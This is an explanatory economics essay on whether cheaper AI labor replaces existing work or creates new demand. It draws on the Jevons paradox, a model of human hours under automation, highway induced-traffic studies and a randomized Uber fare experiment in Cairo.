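# Whether cheap AI labor replaces existing work or creates new demand

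## What is the difference between replacing work and creating demand for it?

AI labor is work an AI system does that somebody could otherwise pay a person to do, such as translating a contract, answering a support call or writing a program. When it costs a small fraction of the human price, buyers can use it to replace work that people already do, so they need fewer translators for the same contracts. They can also order work that nobody would have paid for before. For example, a company that used to translate only its largest contracts might now translate all of them. Most price cuts bring some of both. Many disagreements about AI and jobs, the income of AI companies, the growth of data centers and the safety of wide deployment are about how much of each to expect.

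Transport economists faced the same problem decades ago. The added traffic on a widened road comes partly from drivers who used to take another route and partly from trips that people would not otherwise have made. A planner who confuses the two will misjudge the road's value. The terms transport economists use apply to AI with little change. Energy economists supply a few more, including the Jevons paradox, a name people now apply to almost any good news about cheap AI.

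### Diverted demand and new demand

Bessen (2018), in *AI and Jobs*, retells an example that the French engineer Jules Dupuit published in 1844. When stone gets cheaper, its existing buyers pay less and other people begin to buy it, some to build with in place of brick or wood and others to pave roads. Both uses raise the quarry's sales. A builder who switches from brick would have put up the wall anyway, so the brickmaker loses business. This is diverted demand, the use of a cheaper good or service in place of something people already did or bought. If the town would have left its road unpaved at the old price, the paving takes no business from the brickmaker. It is new demand, or induced demand, meaning use that would not have happened at all without the lower price (or, for road traffic, without the added capacity).

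Work that people did for themselves also counts as diverted. Someone who asks an AI system to draft a letter they would have written themselves has replaced labor, though no one loses wages. In every case, the distinction depends on what the buyer would have done at the old price. Sales figures don't show this, so researchers have to ask buyers or compare them with similar buyers who did not get the lower price.

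The price elasticity of demand, usually written ε (epsilon), measures the total response as the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one percent. It is technically negative, since price and quantity move in opposite directions, but economists often drop the sign. Demand is elastic when ε is above one and inelastic when it is below. For large price changes, economists usually simplify by assuming a constant elasticity, so the quantity is multiplied by (new price ÷ old price)^(−ε). If the price halves, the quantity grows by 41 percent at an elasticity of 0.5, doubles at 1 and quadruples at 2. Total spending (price times quantity) falls by 29 percent at an elasticity of 0.5, stays level at 1 and doubles at 2.

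Elasticity can be measured for a single product or a whole market, and treating a product-level figure as a market-level one is a common way to overestimate how much demand will grow. If one translation agency cuts its price by 10 percent and sells 30 percent more, its product-level elasticity is about 3. If every agency makes the same cut and the total volume of translation grows by 5 percent, the market-level elasticity is about 0.5. Both figures can be correct for the same city in the same year, because most of the first agency's new customers came from its rivals. Even a market-level figure can include work diverted from outside the market, such as translation that bilingual office staff used to do alongside their main jobs.

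The definition also assumes that only the price has changed. Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner (2015), in *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy*, warn that real products often improve in several ways at once. For example, a more efficient air conditioner may also be smaller and fit windows that the old one did not, so extra sales reflect its size as well as its running cost. AI models tend to get cheaper and better at the same time, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of price alone.

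### Rebound and the Jevons paradox

Energy economists came to this subject from the other side. They wanted to know how much energy a more efficient machine would save, and found that people use a machine more once it is cheaper to run. The rebound effect is the part of the expected saving that people use up in this way. Stern (2020), in *How Large is the Economy-Wide Rebound Effect?*, writes it as

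R = 1 − (actual saving ÷ potential saving).

Gillingham and colleagues illustrate the rebound effect with an air conditioner that uses 100 kilowatt-hours a year. A more efficient model should save 10 of them. If its owner runs it longer and uses one extra kilowatt-hour, the actual saving is 9 and the rebound is 10 percent. When demand for cooling has an elasticity of 0.5 with respect to its running cost, extra use cancels about half of the saving from a small gain in efficiency.

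If the rebound passes 100 percent, total energy use goes up, which economists call backfire or the Jevons paradox. Jevons, an English economist, argued in *The Coal Question* (1865) that engines and furnaces that needed less coal for the same work would increase Britain's total coal consumption. He expected people to buy so much more iron and steam power once they were cheaper, and to find so many new uses for them, that growth in the number of furnaces and engines would outweigh the coal saved in each one.

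Jevons's best figures came from Scottish ironworks, where the coal needed per ton of iron fell to less than a third of its former amount and total coal consumption then rose tenfold, which implies roughly a thirtyfold increase in iron. But this happened during rapid industrialization, when demand for iron would have grown even at a constant price, and Jevons had no way to separate that growth from the effect of efficiency. Modern research is less favorable to the paradox, at least for single products. Gillingham and colleagues find little support for backfire. Stern agrees that the direct response of users tends to be modest, but he points to some recent studies of whole economies that put total rebound near 100 percent once they include indirect effects such as growth and shifts toward energy-intensive goods. He does not regard that as settled. Energy researchers have established that rebound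 occurs but still disagree about how large it is, though commentators on AI often cite their work as if it had established the paradox.

### Three claims under one name

In the debate over AI, "Jevons" can mean that total use of a resource rises, that total spending rises, or that more people find work. The ambiguity comes partly from Jevons himself, who made all three claims within a page. Alongside his argument about coal, he wrote that lower taxes and tolls often bring in more gross revenue, and that many seamstresses earned more after the sewing machine arrived. He treated these as instances of one principle, but use, spending and employment are different quantities, and a price cut can easily raise one while lowering another.

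Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, used the name for the first claim. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a chatbot built at a fraction of the cost of its American competitors, and technology shares fell sharply. "Jevons paradox strikes again!" Nadella wrote, predicting that use of AI would soar as it got cheaper. NPR's *Why the AI world is suddenly obsessed with a 160-year-old economics paradox* (2025) presented this as reassurance for investors. But investors care about spending, which may not rise even if use soars. If the price falls by 90 percent and use triples, sellers take in 70 percent less.

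The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson applies the idea to workers. In NPR's account, his example of productivity increasing employment is airline pilots. Jets let each pilot cover far more miles, flying got cheaper, and people flew so much more that airlines needed more pilots. The opposite example is farming, which employed 40 percent of American workers around 1900 and employs less than 2 percent now, because people did not eat enough extra food to offset each farmer's higher productivity. Brynjolfsson expects employment in some occupations to grow as it did for pilots.

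Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, makes a much broader prediction in *The Jevons Employment Effect from AI* (2026). He argues that cheaper legal, accounting and consulting work will increase the number of firms and workers in those fields. His chart of that mechanism illustrates the idea and uses no data. The other two charts show falling unemployment among young people and record numbers of new businesses, which could have many causes. Angelo (2026), in *A 160-year-old paradox explains why AI will create more lawyers and accountants*, raises a better question, which neither chart can answer: whether there is a large unmet demand for legal memos and financial models, or whether most people who wanted one already had one.

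*Will Neural Scaling Laws Activate Jevons' Paradox in AI Labor Markets?* (Narayanan and Pace, 2025) uses the phrase for growing adoption of AI that substitutes for human labor, which is nearly the opposite of what Slok means by it.

Each claim requires a different elasticity of demand. Spending on a service rises after a price cut if the elasticity is above one, whatever inputs the service uses. For total use of a resource to rise when a service needs less of it, the elasticity required depends on the resource's share of the price. Suppose fuel makes up a quarter of the cost of a trip, and engines come to need one percent less of it. The trip gets only a quarter of a percent cheaper, so the elasticity of demand for trips would have to exceed about 4 for total fuel use to rise. The threshold falls to one only when the resource is the whole cost. The condition for human employment to rise is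 the strictest of the three, and showing why takes a little algebra.

### How many hours are left for people

When workers become more productive, employment in their industry grows if the price elasticity of demand is above one and shrinks if it is below one. Most writers on automation have this rule in mind, and Bessen derives it from a simple model. Suppose that making cloth takes only labor, and that A is the amount of cloth a worker makes in an hour. Competition pushes the price down to the hourly wage divided by A, and the hours of work needed equal the quantity customers want divided by A. If A rises by one percent, the price falls by one percent, customers buy ε percent more, where ε is the elasticity, and hours change by ε − 1 percent. Bessen uses the rule to explain why textiles, steel and cars each added workers for decades and later shed them.

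The cloth model leaves out the cost of everything other than labor, and the cost of the machine. Both matter for AI. Let labor be a share θ (theta) of the cost of one unit of a service, say one completed tax return. AI takes over a share s of the human hours, at a fraction k of what those hours cost before. If the old unit cost was 1, the new cost consists of

- 1 − θ for rent, equipment and everything else that is not labor,
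- θ(1 − s) for the hours that people still work,
- θsk for the AI that does the rest.

The sum is 1 − θs(1 − k). If the price falls in proportion to the cost, and demand has a constant elasticity, output changes by the factor

[1 − θs(1 − k)]^(−ε).

Each unit now takes only 1 − s of the human hours it used to take, so total human hours change by the factor

(1 − s) × [1 − θs(1 − k)]^(−ε).

Bessen's rule is the special case in which labor is the only cost (θ = 1) and the machine is free (k = 0). The expression then simplifies to (1 − s)^(1−ε), which is greater than one exactly when ε is greater than one.

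If labor is 60 percent of a service's cost and AI does half of the hours at a tenth of the human price, then θ = 0.6, s = 0.5 and k = 0.1. The new unit cost is 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.73 times the old one. In the results below, every quantity is a multiple of its old level.

| Elasticity | Output | Customers' total spending | Human hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.17 | 0.85 | 0.585 |
| 1 | 1.37 | 1.00 | 0.685 |
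| 2 | 1.88 | 1.37 | 0.938 |
| 2.2 | 2.00 | 1.46 | 1.00 |

Total human hours break even only when the price elasticity of demand is about 2.2. AI has halved the labor in each unit, so output must double to restore those hours, and a 27 percent price cut has to produce that doubling. The price falls by only 27 percent because 40 percent of the original cost wasn't labor and the AI also costs money. In general, the break-even elasticity is ln(1 − s) ÷ ln[1 − θs(1 − k)], where s is the share of labor AI replaces, θ is labor's share of the original cost, and k is the cost of AI as a fraction of the cost of the labor it replaces. It equals one only in Bessen's special case, where labor is the only cost and AI is free, and is higher otherwise.

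When the elasticity of demand is between 1 and 2.2, the industry grows but people work fewer hours in it. At an elasticity of 2, customers buy 88 percent more and spend 37 percent more, while people work 6 percent fewer hours. Angelo describes a similar pattern in accounting, where software eliminated bookkeeping jobs even as the industry expanded. Growth in the market for legal or financial services is therefore very little evidence of what is happening to employment in it.

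The example favors workers by assuming that firms pass the whole saving on to customers. NPR lists lower prices as a separate condition for job growth, between higher productivity and a strong response from consumers. If firms keep half of the saving as profit, the price falls only to 0.865 of its old level, and at an elasticity of 2 human hours drop to 0.67 of their old level instead of 0.94. If firms keep all of it, customers buy no more than before and hours fall by half.

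The formula includes only hours in the service that got cheaper, so it misses work lost when customers switch from other services. At an elasticity of 2, output grows by 88 percent. Suppose a third of that growth came from customers of a neighboring service that used as many human hours per unit as the first service originally did. The neighbor would lose hours equal to 29 percent of the first service's original total, raising the combined loss from 6 percent of that total to about 35 percent. But customers who save money on tax returns will spend some of it elsewhere, which can create jobs that a single-industry calculation leaves out.

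*Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, 2026) simulates the same forces in a labor market where people have to look for work. In the simulation, 300 human job seekers compete for openings at 25 firms with AI workers who are paid 70 percent of the human wage. When the elasticity of demand for a single firm's product was 1.5, about 22 fewer people had jobs than in identical runs without AI. The loss was about 12 people at an elasticity of 2, about 2 at 4, and too small to tell from zero at 8. Fofanah chose the parameters instead of estimating them from data and held wages fixed. Because the elasticities are for single firms, the 4 and the 8 aren't comparable to figures for a whole market. Only the direction of the result carries over: employment fell even at elasticities of 1.5 and 2.

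Fofanah also found that more human jobs were lost when AI was expensive. With AI at the full human wage, about 28 fewer people had work. AI ended up with between 35 and 38 percent of the jobs at every price, so its price had little effect on how much work was automated. The formula gives the same result for a fixed s, because AI that costs as much as a person (k = 1) leaves the price of the product unchanged, so people lose hours and no extra customers arrive. For a given amount of automation, the remaining workers are better off when AI is cheap. In practice, a lower price also gives firms a reason to automate more.

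### When AI can do the whole job

As s rises toward one, the human share of each unit, 1 − s, goes to zero, while output grows toward a ceiling because the price has a floor. In the tax-return example, the cost cannot fall below 0.46 of its old level even if AI does every hour, because 0.40 goes on things other than labor and 0.06 on the AI itself. At an elasticity of 2, that price raises output to at most 4.7 times its old level. Human hours fall to 0.38 of their old total when AI does 90 percent of the hours, and to 0.05 when it does 99 percent.

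A higher elasticity delays this but doesn't prevent it. At an elasticity of 3, human hours rise to about 1.3 times their old level when AI does 57 percent of the work. They return to the old level at about 83 percent and fall to a tenth of it at 99 percent. The one mathematical exception is a service with free AI and no other costs, because its price would approach zero. Even then, human hours are zero once AI does everything. Bessen makes the same point that once technology replaces people completely, demand for the product no longer affects employment, because none of that demand is for human work.

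How close s gets to one depends on how easily AI can stand in for people, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. This differs from the price elasticity of demand. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) contrasts a value of 0.5, at which firms mostly need both technology and workers, with a value of 5, at which they can readily swap one for the other. It concludes that cheaper technology makes an occupation grow only if customers respond strongly to price and the technology is a poor substitute for the worker. Pilots met both conditions, since passengers responded strongly to price and every jet still needed a crew.

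Most past automation has been partial. Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 American census, Bessen found only one, elevator operator, that had disappeared by 2010 largely because of automation. Bessen expected AI to follow the same pattern for 10 or 20 years, reasoning that the AI of 2018 failed badly at many tasks people do. That judgment has held up much less well than the algebra.

### Four forecasts

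Forecasting job losses requires an estimate of human hours, which depend on how much of the work AI takes over and how customers respond to the price. AI companies' revenue is price times quantity, so a price cut raises it if the elasticity of demand is above one and lowers it if the elasticity is below one. The relevant elasticity is that of the whole market, not of one supplier's product. Computing use depends on how many tasks AI performs and how much computation each takes, so it can fall even as people use AI more, if efficiency improves fast enough. Expected harm depends on how much people use AI and how often that use goes wrong. For harm, new demand is not simply the better outcome, because tasks that nobody would have done before can only add mistakes, while AI taking over existing tasks also removes the mistakes people would have made.

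## Does widening a road create new traffic?

In *The Law of Peak-Hour Expressway Congestion* (1962), the American economist Anthony Downs made the best-known claim about road widening, proposing that rush-hour congestion on urban commuter expressways rises to fill the road's capacity. He explained why to a Senate committee in his *Testimony on Peak-Hour Traffic Congestion* (2002). Traffic on a widened road moves faster at first. People then switch to it from other routes, other times of day, and buses and trains, until the peak is as slow as before. Downs still saw some benefit in the extra lanes, since the road carries more vehicles an hour and the peak may be shorter.

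Most of this convergence is diverted demand, since the drivers and former bus passengers were already traveling. Downs's law could therefore hold on an expressway even if nobody in the city made an extra trip. To find out whether widening creates travel, researchers have to measure vehicle kilometers traveled, the total distance driven across a whole area. Studies of single roads, which go back to the 1940s, can't answer the question because counting cars on the new lanes doesn't show where those cars came from.

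In *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion*, Duranton and Turner (2011) studied 228 American metropolitan areas and found that when an area gets 1 percent more interstate highway, total driving on its interstates rises by about 1 percent. They took this as confirmation of Downs's law, though Downs's claim was about speed on one road at rush hour and theirs is about all the interstate traffic in a metropolitan area.

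### Traffic as a market

Duranton and Turner treat driving as a good whose price is mostly the driver's time. In a typical American metropolitan area, a kilometer of driving took about 26 cents of the driver's time, valued at half the hourly wage, and about 3 cents of fuel, both in 2008 dollars.

Let R be the lane kilometers of road in a city (length times number of lanes), Q the distance people drive, and C(R, Q) the total cost to all drivers. Each driver bears the average cost, C ÷ Q, which rises with Q because cars slow one another down. P(Q) is the most that anyone would pay for one more kilometer. Traffic settles at the level Q* where

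P(Q*) = C(R, Q*) ÷ Q*.

Traffic settles at a level, Q, below which somebody would gain by making another trip and above which somebody would be better off staying at home. New lanes reduce the average cost of a trip at any given level of traffic, so traffic settles at a larger Q with a lower average cost.

The model predicts that traffic will grow, but not by how much. That depends on the capacity elasticity, the percentage rise in distance driven when lane kilometers rise by one percent. At an elasticity of 0.5, a 10 percent expansion brings 5 percent more traffic, so each lane carries about 5 percent less than before. At an elasticity of one, each lane carries as much as it did before. Earlier studies of counties, states and small groups of cities had mostly found elasticities between 0.3 and 0.7, which would mean that widening partly relieves congestion.

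### Three old maps

Duranton and Turner had data on the length, number of lanes and daily traffic of the interstates in each of the 228 areas for 1983, 1993 and 2003. Simply comparing areas with many lanes to areas with few is misleading, because traffic also affects road building. The comparison overstates the effect of roads on traffic if states build where they expect traffic to grow, and understates it if they build to prop up declining cities. This is an identification problem, because the correlation between roads and traffic can't by itself separate the effect of each on the other.

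Comparing how each area changed over a decade removes its permanent features, such as climate. But a factory opening in 1985 could still bring both traffic and a new highway. Duranton and Turner therefore looked for instruments, which are variables that predict how many roads an area has today but have no other connection with how much people there drive. They found three on old maps:

- The 1947 plan for the interstate system. Its planners wanted to connect the main cities and serve national defense. The kilometers they gave each area closely match its population in 1950 and have no correlation with its growth at the time.
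- The railroads of 1898. Builders later turned many abandoned lines into roads, and the companies that laid the track wanted quick profits in a much smaller and more agricultural economy.
- The routes of major expeditions between 1835 and 1850. Explorers looked for easy ways across the country, and many interstates follow them.

The estimate takes two steps. The first predicts each area's lane kilometers from the old maps, population and geography. The second relates actual traffic to the predicted lane kilometers, leaving out road building not predicted from the maps. Both steps must include population because large cities got more planned highway and have more drivers.

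| Method | Capacity elasticity of interstates |
|---|---|
| Comparing areas, no adjustments | 1.24 |
| Comparing areas, adjusted for population and geography | 0.86 |
| Comparing changes over ten years | 1.00 |
| All three instruments | 1.03 |
| 1947 plan alone | 1.10 |
| 1898 railroads alone | 1.03 |
| Exploration routes alone | 0.75 |

Duranton and Turner's preferred estimate is 1.03, with a standard error of 0.11, so the data are compatible with anything from about 0.8 to 1.25. The exploration routes alone give an even wider range. Their strongest evidence is that methods with different potential flaws give similar results. The instruments also gave a higher estimate than the adjusted comparison of areas, which suggests that states had built more where demand for travel was weak, contrary to the usual suspicion that they build more where it is strong.

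The instruments explain only part of the gap with earlier work, since the adjusted comparison gives 0.86 without them. National coverage probably explains some of the rest, and the ten-year intervals may too, because they leave time for people and firms to move. The old maps predict too little about other major urban roads to be useful there. Simple comparisons for those roads gave 0.67 to 0.89, and Duranton and Turner say the evidence only suggests that the law extends to them.

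They also tested whether buses reduce traffic. If the law holds, new drivers should replace any who switch to buses, leaving total traffic unchanged. Across the same areas, the number of buses had no consistent effect on interstate traffic.

### Where the extra traffic came from

Duranton and Turner then tried to account for the traffic that a 10 percent expansion of an area's interstates would bring.

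| Source | Share of the added interstate traffic |
|---|---|
| More driving by residents | 9–39% |
| Trucks and other commercial traffic | 19–29% |
| People moving to the area | 5–21% |
| Diversion from other major roads | 0–10% |

The ranges are wide because each share combines several estimates. Household surveys, for example, indicate that residents drive about 1.1 percent more after such an expansion, but don't record on which roads. This extra driving makes up 9 percent of the new interstate traffic if residents spread it over all roads, and 39 percent if they do all of it on interstates. The four sources add up to a third of the new traffic if every share is at the bottom of its range, and 99 percent if every share is at the top.

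Diversion looks small, but Duranton and Turner could measure it only between major roads in the same area. They had no traffic counts for local streets, which carried about 14 percent of urban traffic. They also couldn't measure shifts between cities. A family that moves from Cleveland to Houston adds driving in Houston and reduces it in Cleveland, and long-haul truckers shift traffic when they choose a route through a city with better highways. Up to half of a city's added traffic could therefore have come from elsewhere in the country. Like the translation agency that grows by taking its rivals' customers, a city can gain traffic that other places lose, so a national government should expect less new travel from a widening program than the sum of the local estimates.

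### How general is the law?

An average elasticity of one could hide large differences between cities. Chang, Indra and Maiti (2020), in *Does building highways reduce traffic congestion?*, reanalyzed the American data with a method that allows the elasticity to vary among areas with similar populations and geography. The elasticity was 1.45 where traffic was unusually light for such an area (the 10th percentile), 0.92 at the median and 0.80 at the 90th percentile. They reason that busy areas have more traffic that doesn't respond to delay, such as commuting, so new lanes attract proportionally fewer trips. Widening would therefore relieve congestion most in the most congested areas.

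The elasticity probably differs between cities, but the evidence for this is weaker at the top of the range, where it matters most. A second method gave an elasticity of −0.74 at the 90th percentile, which is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Chang and colleagues also simulated the Los Angeles region and got 0.32, but that figure depends on how their model represents shopping trips and the choice between car and transit. The upper estimates from their main method, 0.80 and 0.82, are close to the bottom of Duranton and Turner's margin of error.

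Studies in other countries also find that traffic responds strongly. For Japan's national expressways, Hsu and Zhang (2014) found elasticities between 1.24 and 1.34. Garcia-López, Pasidis and Viladecans-Marsal (2022), in *Congestion in highways when tolls and railroads matter*, studied the 545 largest European cities and found that more highway did not relieve congestion in the long run. Traffic responded much less in cities with road pricing. An earlier version of the paper, quoted by the urban-policy website City Observatory in *The Fundamental, Global Law of Road Congestion*, put the elasticity at 1.9 in cities without tolls and 0.3 in cities with tolls on every highway. These figures are the two ends of a fitted line, so the exact values deserve little weight, but the direction makes sense because drivers still pay the toll after a road is widened.

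City Observatory calls the law "a demonstrated scientific fact" and concludes that cities should stop trying to reduce congestion by widening highways. The European result suggests a more limited claim, that traffic rises about in proportion to capacity where road use is free and the main burden on drivers is time.

### Can more traffic still be worth having?

Duranton and Turner measured how full the lanes were but did not include travel delay in their main estimates. Alex Anas, an economist at the University at Buffalo, considers this a basic flaw. In *“Downs's Law” under the lens of theory* (2024), Anas analyzes a series of models in which a wider road attracts residents, raises productivity or competes with other routes. In every model, travel times end up lower than before the widening, even after the induced traffic arrives. Anas also objects that Duranton and Turner used road length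 instead of width, but this is less persuasive because they counted lane kilometers, which increase when a road is widened. The proofs depend on the models' assumptions and can't establish how much time a real widening saves.

Ossokina, van Ommeren and van Mourik (2023), in *Do highway widenings reduce congestion?*, used sensors in the surface of Dutch highways and found substantial time savings over the six years after a widening, despite much heavier traffic. The benefits in those six years already covered 40 percent of the investment. According to an early summary of the research from the Tinbergen Institute (2020), speed rose by 25 percent and traffic by 30 percent on the widened stretches. The summary also described the exact timing of the widenings as highly random, which makes it unlikely that some other change caused the jump in speed. These results don't contradict the American ones,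 because people and firms may need more than six years to move, and some of the added cars probably came from nearby roads.

Garcia-López, Gómez-Hernández and Sanchis-Guarner (2024), in *Highway traffic in Britain*, found that traffic in Great Britain rose more than in proportion to highway capacity between 2001 and 2020, while population and employment rose less. They infer from a version of Anas's model that driving did not become more costly and that drivers gained overall. But this is hard to reconcile with their traffic estimate, since more vehicles per lane would normally slow driving.

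Their model is more useful for showing when new demand is beneficial. On a congested road, each new driver slows the others, so induced trips use up part of the time saving that attracted them. If extra travelers don't make trips slower or more expensive, existing users keep the whole saving and new users gain as well, so the total benefit grows with the number of new trips. AI is closer to the second case as long as suppliers have spare computing capacity, because a company that starts translating all its contracts doesn't make translation slower or more expensive for anyone else.

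### From capacity to price

The road elasticity of about one measures how traffic responds to added lanes, so it can't be used as the price elasticity of demand for AI. Extra lanes affect drivers only by changing travel time, and the size of that change depends on how congested the road was.

Let ε be the price elasticity of demand for driving, with travel time as the price, and let η (eta) be the percentage by which travel time rises when traffic per lane rises by one percent. Suppose capacity grows by one percent and traffic by ρ (rho) percent, so that ρ is the capacity elasticity. Traffic per lane then falls by 1 − ρ percent and travel time by η(1 − ρ) percent. Drivers respond with εη(1 − ρ) percent more traffic, which has to equal ρ. Solving for ρ gives

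ρ = εη ÷ (1 + εη).

*Downs's Law Revisited* (Anas, 2025) gives worked examples that match this formula for a badly congested road, where η is close to 4. If the price elasticity is 0.5, one percent more capacity raises trips by 0.66 percent and cuts the time cost of each trip by 1.35 percent. If the price elasticity is 0.1, trips still rise by 0.29 percent. The capacity elasticity can therefore look large even when demand is quite inelastic. On an empty road, η is zero, so adding lanes brings no new traffic, however sensitive drivers are to travel time.

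An elasticity of one is also hard to explain by price alone, because in the formula ρ stays below one for any finite ε. Anas cites Chan and Ou (1978), who estimated time elasticities of 0.8 for Boston and 0.4 for Louisville. With η at 4, those imply capacity elasticities of about 0.76 and 0.62. For the capacity elasticity to reach one, the demand curve itself has to shift, as it does when families and trucking firms move toward better roads. Duranton and Turner's figure includes those shifts.

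The highway studies therefore provide no evidence that spending doesn't fall after a price cut, in transport or in AI. For the same reason, new data centers that fill up quickly don't show how buyers respond to price. Ride discounts provide better evidence because they change the price itself.

### Growth that would have come anyway

City Observatory's favorite example is the Katy Freeway in Houston, which has 23 lanes after a $3 billion widening. Within three years, commutes took longer than before the work began. This comparison doesn't show how long they would have taken without the new lanes. Anas illustrates the case with a simple chart in which delay drops when the road opens, then climbs back to its old level because the population and the number of cars keep growing. That can happen even if the widening induces no trips.

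Crediting new lanes with all the traffic growth that accompanies them can greatly overstate their effect. In Duranton and Turner's data, the average area's interstate lane kilometers rose by 12 percent between 1983 and 2003, while its interstate traffic rose by 105 percent. Attributing all of that growth to the new lanes would give a capacity elasticity of about 6. At the estimated elasticity of 1.03, the new lanes account for a traffic increase of only about 13 percent. Population in the average area grew by 26 percent over the same period, and Downs notes that Americans were also adding more than one vehicle for each additional person and driving each vehicle farther.

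Even a study famous for showing that roads create traffic attributes most of the growth in traffic over the period to other causes. The growth in AI use also comes partly from better models and from firms learning to use them. Dividing all of that growth by the fall in price would therefore overstate the effect of price, just as dividing all the growth in traffic by the growth in roads gives an elasticity of 6 for highways.

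## Does a cheaper ride create new travel or replace other travel?

The effect of price on travel is easier to study with ride-hailing apps such as Uber than with roads, because a company can charge people different fares for the same trip on the same day. If it assigns the fares at random, population growth and new jobs affect each fare group alike, and any difference in travel beyond chance comes from the fare. In *The Demand for Mobility*, Christensen and Osman (2023) ran such an experiment in Cairo and tracked all of their participants' travel, including trips taken without Uber.

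### Half-price rides in Cairo

In 2019 Uber texted randomly selected people who had used it in Cairo in the previous four weeks. About 2 percent responded. Christensen and Osman randomly assigned 1,373 volunteers to pay the full fare, 25 percent less or 50 percent less for 12 weeks. The app applied the discount to every fare it displayed, except for luxury cars, and riders could not transfer it.

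Participants switched on Timeline, a Google Maps feature that logs how far a phone's owner travels each day by any means, so that surveyors could measure their total travel. Surveyors phoned them several times during the study and asked them to read out their recent totals. The surveyors also asked which kinds of transport they had used the day before, because Timeline can't distinguish cars from buses in Cairo.

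The estimates changed slightly between versions of the paper. In March 2021, Christensen and Osman reported that half-price Uber raised total travel by 42 percent. In the newest version, Christensen, Nino and Osman report an increase of nearly 49 percent. Osman (2025) dates that version to September 2025 and lists it as accepted by the *Journal of Political Economy*. The detailed figures here come from the January 2025 revision, which has the same headline results for travel.

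With the 50 percent discount, the distance people rode with Uber rose to more than five times its usual level, and the number of Uber trips more than tripled. The table shows these and other results as elasticities, calculated with the constant-elasticity formula, in which the elasticity is 1 if quantity doubles when the price halves.

| Weekly travel | At full fare | With half-price Uber | Elasticity |
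|---|---|---|---|
| Distance with Uber | 13.6 km | 74 km | 2.5 |
| Trips with Uber | 1.5 | 5.2 | 1.8 |
| Trips with any ride-hailing service | 4.0 | 6.3 | 0.7 |
| Distance by all means of travel | 205 km | 306 km | 0.6 |
| Trips by all means of travel | 18.6 | 19.9 | 0.1 |

So the elasticity is roughly 2 for Uber and 0.6 for total distance. Christensen and Osman report 8.96 and 0.99 because they divide the percentage rise in distance by the percentage cut in price. The two methods give similar results for small changes, but theirs gives much higher numbers for large ones, since a price can fall by at most 100 percent but use can rise without limit.

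The elasticity of demand varied somewhat with the price. The 25 percent discount raised the distance people traveled by Uber by 175 percent, an elasticity of 3.5. It raised total travel by about 10 percent, an elasticity of 0.35, but the sample is small enough that the true value could easily be zero.

### What Uber sees and what a traffic planner needs

Uber's data cover only trips taken with Uber. At half price, its riders covered 5.5 times the distance, so they spent about 2.7 times as much, if fares are proportional to distance. That response is what matters to a company setting its prices, whether the riders would otherwise have used a competitor, taken a bus or stayed home. But a forecast of how much more people will travel has to exclude the trips they would have made anyway.

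Riders in the half-price group took 3.7 more Uber trips a week than those who paid the full fare, but only 2.3 more ride-hailing trips of any kind. About 1.3 of the added Uber trips apparently replaced trips on Careem, a similar service in Cairo. Total trips by any form of transport rose by 1.35, so roughly one more Uber trip a week replaced other transport, mostly buses and taxis. A little over a third of the added Uber trips were therefore new, about a third came from a direct competitor and the rest replaced other transport. The split is approximate because it compares Uber's records with survey answers.

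The elasticity of 1.8 for Uber trips is a product-level figure. The 0.7 for all ride-hailing is closer to a market-level one, though it would probably be somewhat higher if Careem had cut its fares too. An AI company that halves its price while its competitors don't is in Uber's position in this experiment, and the elasticity it calculates from its sales records would be product-level.

Measured by distance, however, the cheap rides didn't replace other travel on average. Total distance rose by about 101 kilometers a week and Uber distance by only 61, so people also traveled farther by other means. They may have gone farther on each trip. Someone who used to take a bus to a nearby market and now takes an Uber to a better one across the city makes the same number of trips, but most of the distance is new. People may also have taken Uber one way and a bus or the metro back, and Uber trips to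 and from metro stations did become more common.

The estimated increase in total distance is imprecise, however, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 23 to 76 percent, or elasticities of 0.3 to 0.8. At the bottom of that range, total travel rose by 47 kilometers, and nearly a quarter of the added Uber distance replaced other travel. Christensen and Osman also made a cruder estimate from the number of trips and the length of Uber rides, and found an increase of only 26 percent. They consider the two estimates consistent, but the lower one suggests that 49 percent may be too high.

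Most of the gap between 2.5 and 0.6 comes not from diverted demand but from Uber's small share of travel, which was less than 7 percent of the distance these people traveled. Even if every added Uber kilometer had been new travel, the total would have risen by 30 percent, an elasticity of about 0.4.

The 0.6 measures how all travel responds to the price of one service, so it doesn't show that demand for travel is inelastic. Christensen and Osman estimate that halving Uber's price cut the average money cost of a kilometer, across all the transport their participants used, by 13.7 percent. Travel rose by 49 percent, which implies an elasticity of about 2.7. That figure is probably too high because it attributes the whole increase to the lower price. Riders who switch from a bus to a car usually also save time and feel safer, which probably explains some of the extra travel.

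### Women, men and the bus

Women in the full-fare group traveled 145 kilometers a week and men 261. Halving Uber fares raised women's total travel by 73 percent and men's by about 30 percent, which correspond to elasticities of 0.8 and 0.4. The gap between women's and men's increases in total travel could be due to chance. The evidence of a gap is stronger for distance traveled by Uber, which rose to more than six times its usual level for women and nearly five times for men.

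The bus seems to explain much of this result. Women in the study considered it the least safe way to travel. For men and women combined, half-price Uber cut bus trips from 6.7 to 5.2 a week and the bus's share of all trips by 10 percentage points. Women who had been riding the bus increased their Uber use more than other women did, but their total travel rose no more than other women's, so more of their added Uber use replaced other travel.

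Those diverted trips were still valuable. Compared with women who paid full fares, women with the half-price discount rated their longest recent trip as safer, while men reported no change. Christensen and Osman estimate that the discount was worth 167 Egyptian pounds a week to the average rider. Their estimate for women who had ridden the bus and felt unsafe on public transport is 438 pounds, though it is less precise. Counting only new trips would miss most of the benefit to these women.

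People may have traveled as far by bus after the discount as before, even though they took fewer bus trips. If bus trips were as long as other trips, people would have traveled about 69 kilometers a week by bus before the discount (34 percent of 205) and about 72 after it (24 percent of 306). Christensen and Osman, who did not directly measure the length of bus trips, make a similar assumption and find no significant fall in the distance people traveled by public transport.

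### If everyone got the discount

A discount for a thousand or so people has no noticeable effect on traffic in a city of 20 million. If everyone's fare halved, added congestion would discourage some of the new trips. In Christensen and Osman's preferred model, this congestion makes the increase in car travel about 10 percent smaller, or over 40 percent smaller under the most pessimistic assumptions.

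Even so, the benefits in the model far exceed the costs. In the newest version, the benefits to riders are 6.1 percent of GDP, and the added congestion, pollution and other costs to the public are 0.7 percent. The benefits go to riders, who are richer than the average resident, while everyone in the city shares the costs. These estimates depend on many more assumptions than the experimental results do, including that the share of residents using ride-hailing grows from 20 to 30 percent.

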